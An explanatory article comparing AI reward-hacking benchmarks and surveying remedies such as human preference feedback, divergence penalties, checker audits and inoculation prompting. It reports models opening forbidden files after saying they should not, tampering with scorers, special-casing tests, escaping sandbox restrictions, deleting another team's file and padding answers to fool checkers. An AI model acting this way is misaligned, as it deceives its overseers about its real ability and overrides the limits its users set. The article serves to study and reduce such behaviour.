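In one CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein that binds to a given target, as a test of the model's abilities. After seven designs had failed, it found a colleague's submitted designs. It wrote that it should not look at or copy them, then opened the file with its next command. This shows that a model can know what the user expects and still not do it.

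The second project is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December. Faisal reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. An agent's behavior counts as reward hacking if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared store of software files, and it deletes a large file that another team is still using.

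Three models have an overall score on both trackers. The Gray Swan figures come from Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site.

| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Opus 5.5 cheats far less than the other two models on both trackers, but the trackers rank those two in opposite order. All three rates are lower on Gray Swan's tracker. The gap is larger for Claude Opus 5, whose cheating rate is 14.1% on Gray Swan's tracker but averages 48.8% across nine of CheatBench's ten categories.

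The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of the difference. CheatBench's overall score is a plain average of ten categories, and Opus 5.5 scored 62% in mathematical research, where cheating means opening a planted archive that contains a claimed proof. It scored 20% or less in every other category. Without mathematics, the model's average would be 5.6%, close to Gray Swan's 4.1%. Other models vary even more between categories. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games but in every office task.

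One of CheatBench's ten categories measures how far a model's probability estimate moves towards the user's opinion or financial interest, rather than whether the model attempts to cheat. If the estimate moves from 50% to 60% for a user who hopes the event will happen, the score is 20%, because the estimate has moved a fifth of the way to 100%. This is a useful measure of flattery, but averaging it with the share of tasks in which an agent opened a forbidden file makes the overall score harder to interpret.

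The trackers also test for different kinds of misconduct. An agent that reads every answer key it finds but never damages other people's files would do badly on most of CheatBench and might do well in Gray Swan's storage scenario. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models tend to cheat in different ways. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet for answers, while Claude models got around the restrictions of their isolated environments.

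Results from earlier benchmarks differed much more. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran the same four models on two of them. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and only special-case code can pass, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another coding benchmark, they cheated on at most 2%. The models ranked differently on the researchers' own benchmark, which plants solutions and tests in a folder that the agent should leave alone. GLM-5.2 cheated most often on that benchmark, although it cheated least often on ImpossibleBench.

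Small differences in wording can also change what counts as cheating. CheatBench's chess task adapts an earlier test by Dean Valentine, whose prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms available. An agent might reasonably think this allowed it to consult a chess engine. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask agents to show their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. They argue that an assignment, like a job interview, can create an expectation of honesty without listing every forbidden action. Leaving rules unstated makes the tasks more realistic, but some high scores may partly reflect disagreement about what the task allows.

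The harness, the software that runs the model, also affects the rates. CheatBench normally runs each model in its own developer's harness. When Phan and colleagues ran six models in one general-purpose harness instead, the average rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell slightly, from 51.7% to 49.2%. If Gray Swan connects models to its scenarios differently, that alone could change some of its rates a lot.

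Gray Swan's figures are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The lowest rate on the tracker is 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If the 25 scenarios and five repeats amount to 125 attempts, that rate is a single case of cheating. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a policy on conflicts of interest, according to Faisal, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

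A low rate on either tracker may mean that a model missed the opportunity to cheat. Phan and colleagues caution that a low CheatBench score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. They tested two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four kinds of task and found that both came across fewer of the clues than newer models did. The older models also cheated less often when they did find a clue, so ability doesn't explain the whole difference. There are exceptions to this pattern, such as creative writing, where GPT-5 cheated in 95% of tasks, compared with 35% for the much newer GPT-6 Astra.

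The ranking also changes quickly as companies release new models. When CheatBench first appeared, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 48.2%, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). In later results, Claude Opus 5.5 had less than a quarter of that rate.

Scores from CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker don't show how much cheating fell between model versions, because both the model and the test changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a cheating rate of 47% on CheatBench, and about three months later GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker. Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of 46% on CheatBench, and version 5.2 had a rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker. The newer versions may well cheat less, but establishing this would require running both versions on the same tasks with the same harness.

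## What keeps a score useful once a system is trained on it?

To keep using a score that can mislead, designers can have people judge the behaviour, limit how far training moves the policy, correct the checker, test the result on something training never used, or change what the model is told. These remedies require different amounts of resources, and some create a new proxy that the model can learn to exploit.

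### Asking people which behaviour is better

A backflip is hard to define in a formula but easy to recognise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgments to train agents that never received the task's own reward. A person watches two clips of the agent, each lasting 1–2 seconds, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on the model's predictions. The person keeps judging new clips as the policy changes.

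The reward model gives every moment in a clip a reward. If the rewards in the two clips add up to S₁ and S₂, it predicts

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂)

Totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. If people keep choosing clip 2 anyway, training raises S₂ relative to S₁.

Training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, though, the agent outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human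 preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand and got a less elegant flip.

The method keeps much of the speed of an automatic score because people judge less than 1% of what the agent does, and the reward model scores the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage.

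But people can only judge what they see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

The reward model is also a proxy, and it is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips it learned from. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long, repetitive rallies.

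In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. A finished reward model should make learning easier, but in no game did the new agents do significantly better than the original ones. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The researchers found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. With continuing feedback, the annotator could mark down an exploit once the agent started using it often.

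This is weaker evidence for human oversight than it sounds, because in most of these experiments the annotator was a program that compared clips by the real game score. A camera angle can't fool such a program. Human feedback worked clearly less well than the program's in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and this trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Continuing feedback can correct a reward model only where the annotator's judgement is sound.

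### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

training reward = proxy reward − β × KL divergence

A larger β strengthens the penalty and keeps the model closer to its starting point. Like early stopping, this limits how far training can push the proxy but doesn't fix the proxy's faults. The penalty may also measure the wrong kind of distance, because it compares the probabilities of actions, and small differences in those can lead to very different outcomes.

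Suppose a delivery robot is moving along a corridor with a one-way door into a storeroom. At each move, the robot has a 0.1% chance of going through the door under the original policy and a 1% chance under the new one. The KL divergence between the two policies' choices is only 0.014 nats per move, but after 200 moves, the robot has an 18% chance of being in the storeroom under the original policy and an 87% chance under the new one.

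Suppose another policy takes the original route but blinks its left light on 90% of moves instead of 50%. Its KL divergence is 0.37 nats per move. An action penalty is therefore 26 times as large per move for this policy as for the one that ends up in the storeroom, although this policy's route hasn't changed.

*Correlated Proxies* proposes penalising differences in the states a policy visits, using the chi-squared divergence:

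χ² = sum over states of (new share − original share)² / original share

In the robot example, counting only where the robot is after 200 moves, χ² is about 3.2 for the policy that uses the door and 0 for the one that blinks. Dividing by the original policy's share puts a very large penalty on visiting places that policy hardly ever reached, where designers have the least evidence that the proxy works.

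The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why this can protect the true objective. Suppose that both rewards depend only on the state, that each is measured in units of its standard deviation under the original policy, and that their correlation under that policy is r. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2, the true gain is at least 0.25 when the χ² divergence between the new and original policies is 9. At a divergence of 16, the lower bound falls to −0.5, so the new policy could be worse than the original. A proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward needs a smaller penalty on divergence.

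*Correlated Proxies* compared penalties on states with penalties on actions in traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and language-model training. Penalties on states led to better true performance in all four. In some tasks, it was hard to find an action penalty that prevented reward hacking and still allowed a worthwhile improvement.

The task has too many states to list, so a second neural network has to estimate how much the two policies differ in the states they visit. That adds computation and another source of error. The method also needs a sensible original policy. The penalty applies to inspired departures from that policy as well as harmful ones, so a strong enough penalty would probably have ruled out Move 37.

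### Testing the checker before training on it

Designers who add a penalty accept that the proxy is faulty. Sometimes they can find the fault before training starts by giving the checker pairs of answers whose true quality they know and counting how often it scores the worse one higher.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which software can calculate the true quality of an answer exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. A language model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out which features caused the decision in each one.

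The researchers audited several faulty checkers and then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each. The model's explanations had a true score of 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| What the checker rewards | How often it prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right features | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
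| The right features, but it can't tell some related ones apart | 3.0% | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Citing the features that mattered, with no penalty for extra ones | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| The right features, but it misreads each one 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| The right decision, whatever the explanation | 50.4% | 0.714 |

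The model learned to pad its explanations when it was trained with a checker that only tested whether they cited enough of the important features. If three features settle a decision, an explanation that cites those three gets full marks, and so does one that adds five irrelevant features. The true score combines the share of cited features that matter with the share of important features cited, so it gives the padded explanation about 0.55 instead of 1. In one of the padding runs, the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

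With the checker that scored only the decision, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Its decisions were almost always right, so every answer in those steps got the same reward.

Arunkumar and colleagues also recorded whether each checker scored too high or too low on average. For the same amount of misranking that reached the model, checkers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. They therefore advise designers to prefer a checker that errs on the low side. But in the table, the checker that misread features scored too low on average and still did almost as much harm as the one that encouraged padding. Its errors affected every training step, whereas the padding checker gave no signal in a third to almost half of the steps.

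In the audit, a language model acting as the checker ranked the worse explanation higher only 9% of the time and scored slightly too low on average. The researchers had guessed that it would invite hacking, because it gave generous scores at the start of training, but the model trained on it finished at 0.865, level with the models trained on the exact checker.

The general pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and another model. The padding checker did harm in all ten repeat runs, although in three the harm was too small to distinguish from chance. The harm ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters. In most other tasks nobody can calculate the true score, so designers would have to audit the checker against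 a sample of expert-graded answers.

### Paying for an answer as well as a format

Some checkers accurately measure one requirement but ignore most of what the user wants. For example, a user may ask for an explanation that contains exactly five numbers, and a program can count the numbers but not judge the explanation. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, report that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one such request with little more than the digits 0 to 4. The answer got full marks from the program, but language-model judges gave it 2 out of 10 for quality. When the request didn't specify how many numbers to include, the model's answer scored 9.33 for quality.

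Training on these checks makes the problem worse. Across five set-ups with small models, training raised the share of conditions met from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered the average quality of answers from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

The proposed fix, CALIF, uses the original model to estimate how natural an answer would be if the request lacked the added condition. Simply rewarding natural answers failed because the models learned to repeat predictable phrases. CALIF therefore sets a range for each request, from the score of the original model's answer to the full request up to the score of its answer without the condition.

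Suppose these limits on predictability are −1.2 and −0.7, with higher values meaning more predictable. An answer that meets its only condition earns 1 if its predictability is below −1.2, 1.1 if it is within the range, and 0 if it is above −0.7. The small bonus favours compliant answers that also address the request, and the upper limit removes the reward for empty repetition.

With CALIF, the models met 34.6% of conditions and their quality score was 4.59, slightly above where it started. They kept less than half of the improvement on the checks, but what remained was more genuine. Among requests where training turned a failed check into a pass, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 without it. CALIF needs no extra model and at most one extra calculation per answer. However, it assumes that the original model already answers well, and the quality scores come from another language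 model, which may have blind spots.

### Checking some of the accepted answers

An audit before training can miss an exploit that appears only later. Moya and colleagues showed that a verifier's own feedback can't reveal the errors it accepts. They also proved that no correction based only on that feedback can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sacrificing correct answers. This result also applies to penalties for moving away from the original model.

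Their method therefore audits some of the answers the verifier accepts during training and pushes the model away from the wrong ones. Before applying that push, it removes any part that would slow the rise in the verifier's reward. The rest shifts the model from wrong answers that the verifier accepts towards correct ones.

After ordinary training, the model answered only 2.2% of new prompts correctly on the digit-replacement task. Auditing every accepted answer raised this to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The effect is large, but the task was artificial and the audits were always right.

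Auditing a quarter of accepted answers would also take a lot of human work at full scale. One person would need more than 440 years to grade all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training answers. If a verifier accepted half of them, auditing a quarter of those would still take about 55 years. Automatic audits, such as a slow and thorough set of tests, would take less human work, but they would need to catch errors that the verifier misses.

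### Tests that training never uses

Designers can also keep some tests out of training and use them only to evaluate the finished model. If a program has memorised the visible test cases, it will probably fail on hidden ones. This method takes few resources and doesn't slow training, but it can only detect a problem, not prevent it.

Yoon and colleagues found the damage in their instruction-following experiments by testing the models on three held-out benchmarks that grade answers against detailed criteria. The models trained only on the automatic checks beat the original models on 14 of 45 measures, compared with 40 for the models trained with CALIF.

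But a held-out test can have the same fault as the training score. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding model on real access policies it had never seen. It still cited nearly every feature, which happened to raise its score on those policies, and it got the highest overall score of all the models. Only the separate figure for irrelevant citations showed the problem.

Held-out tests also wear out with reuse, even if nobody leaks the questions. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests them all on the same 100 questions. Chance alone gives their results a standard deviation of

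√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average. The team picks it and reports an improvement of 9 points, but it will score only about 70% on 100 new questions. This is regressional Goodhart, because choosing the highest score also chooses the luckiest version. Since the team used the test to choose the version, the winning score is no longer a fair measure of it.

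With 10,000 questions, the winner would score only about 71%. More questions reduce the effect of luck, but they don't help if developers study the failures and write training tasks that resemble them, because the test then gradually becomes part of training. A team can slow this by using one set of questions for everyday decisions and saving another for a single final evaluation. It then has to keep writing new questions, so the automatic score loses some of the convenience that made it attractive.

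### Telling the model not to cheat, or that it may

Language models can follow instructions, so developers can ask them not to exploit a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried this in all eight of their settings, naming the specific exploit each time. The instruction reduced cheating for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely cheated before. Invalid sales nearly disappeared in the sales setting, but cheating fell less in the two coding settings that contained a wrong test. The researchers expect smaller reductions in real use, because developers won't know every exploit they would need to name.

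They also let models decline impossible tasks. In the data-entry setting, where one task's file is empty, they told models to skip anything they could not solve, and cheating fell below 3% for every model except Grok, which still cheated 7% of the time. The option worked less well in the coding settings. Across all the impossible tasks, it greatly reduced cheating by models from OpenAI and xAI, but for the others it made no difference or slightly increased the rate. The option could also lead models to give up on tasks they could have solved, so it is worth measuring how often that happens.

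More general rules also reduce cheating. Roth and colleagues gave five models text games with planted shortcuts and either stated only the rules of the game, told the models to follow them strictly, or explicitly prohibited hacking. Each stronger instruction lowered the cheating rate in all five models, but no model stopped cheating entirely. Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference overall, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under greater pressure.

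These experiments changed the instructions given to finished models. During training, telling a model not to cheat can backfire if cheating still earns a high reward. A model that cheats anyway learns the exploit and also learns to ignore what it was told.

Inoculation prompting removes this contradiction by telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues argue in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that bringing out a trait during training can suppress it later. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so it should have less to learn about deceiving or disobeying people. It should then be less likely to cheat when users give it instructions without that permission. The insecure-code research by Owain Evans and colleagues supports part of this reasoning, since their model did not become harmful in general when requests for insecure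 code came with a harmless reason.

There are good reasons not to rely on permission alone. The model still practises the exploit, its training score still overstates its ability, and each rewarded exploit replaces an honest solution it could have learned from. Developers must either know roughly what the exploit is or give permission so broad that it might excuse other misconduct. The method also depends on the model recognising when it has permission, so a user who writes "just make the tests pass" could accidentally bring the habit back. When developers know about an exploit and can fix the checker, fixing it is safer than permitting the exploit.

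### What each remedy costs

The table compares the remedies using Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect. The matches are approximate, since one exploit can involve several kinds.

| Remedy | Main cost | Goodhart effect it mainly addresses | Does training stay fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons throughout training | Hours of human judgement | Extremal | Mostly, because a reward model does the grading |
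| Penalty on actions | Some lost improvement | Extremal | Yes |
| Penalty on states visited | Some lost improvement and another network | Extremal | Mostly |
| Auditing or repairing the checker | A sample of answers of known quality | Causal | Yes |
| Auditing accepted answers | Expert time throughout training | Causal and extremal | Only if audits are few or automatic |
| Held-out tests | New questions as old ones wear out | Detects all kinds, if the test has different faults | Yes |
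| Instructions and a way to give up | Very little | Adversarial | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | A model that has learned the exploit | None directly; it aims to stop cheating from spreading | Yes |

Auditing the checker is probably the best place to start when designers can get a few hundred reliable judgements. They only need to collect those judgements once, and the checker can then grade millions of answers. If they can't tell good answers from bad ones even in a small sample, the other remedies also have little reliable evidence to draw on. A penalty can still keep the policy near behaviour that people already accept, but it also prevents some of the improvement that training was meant to provide.
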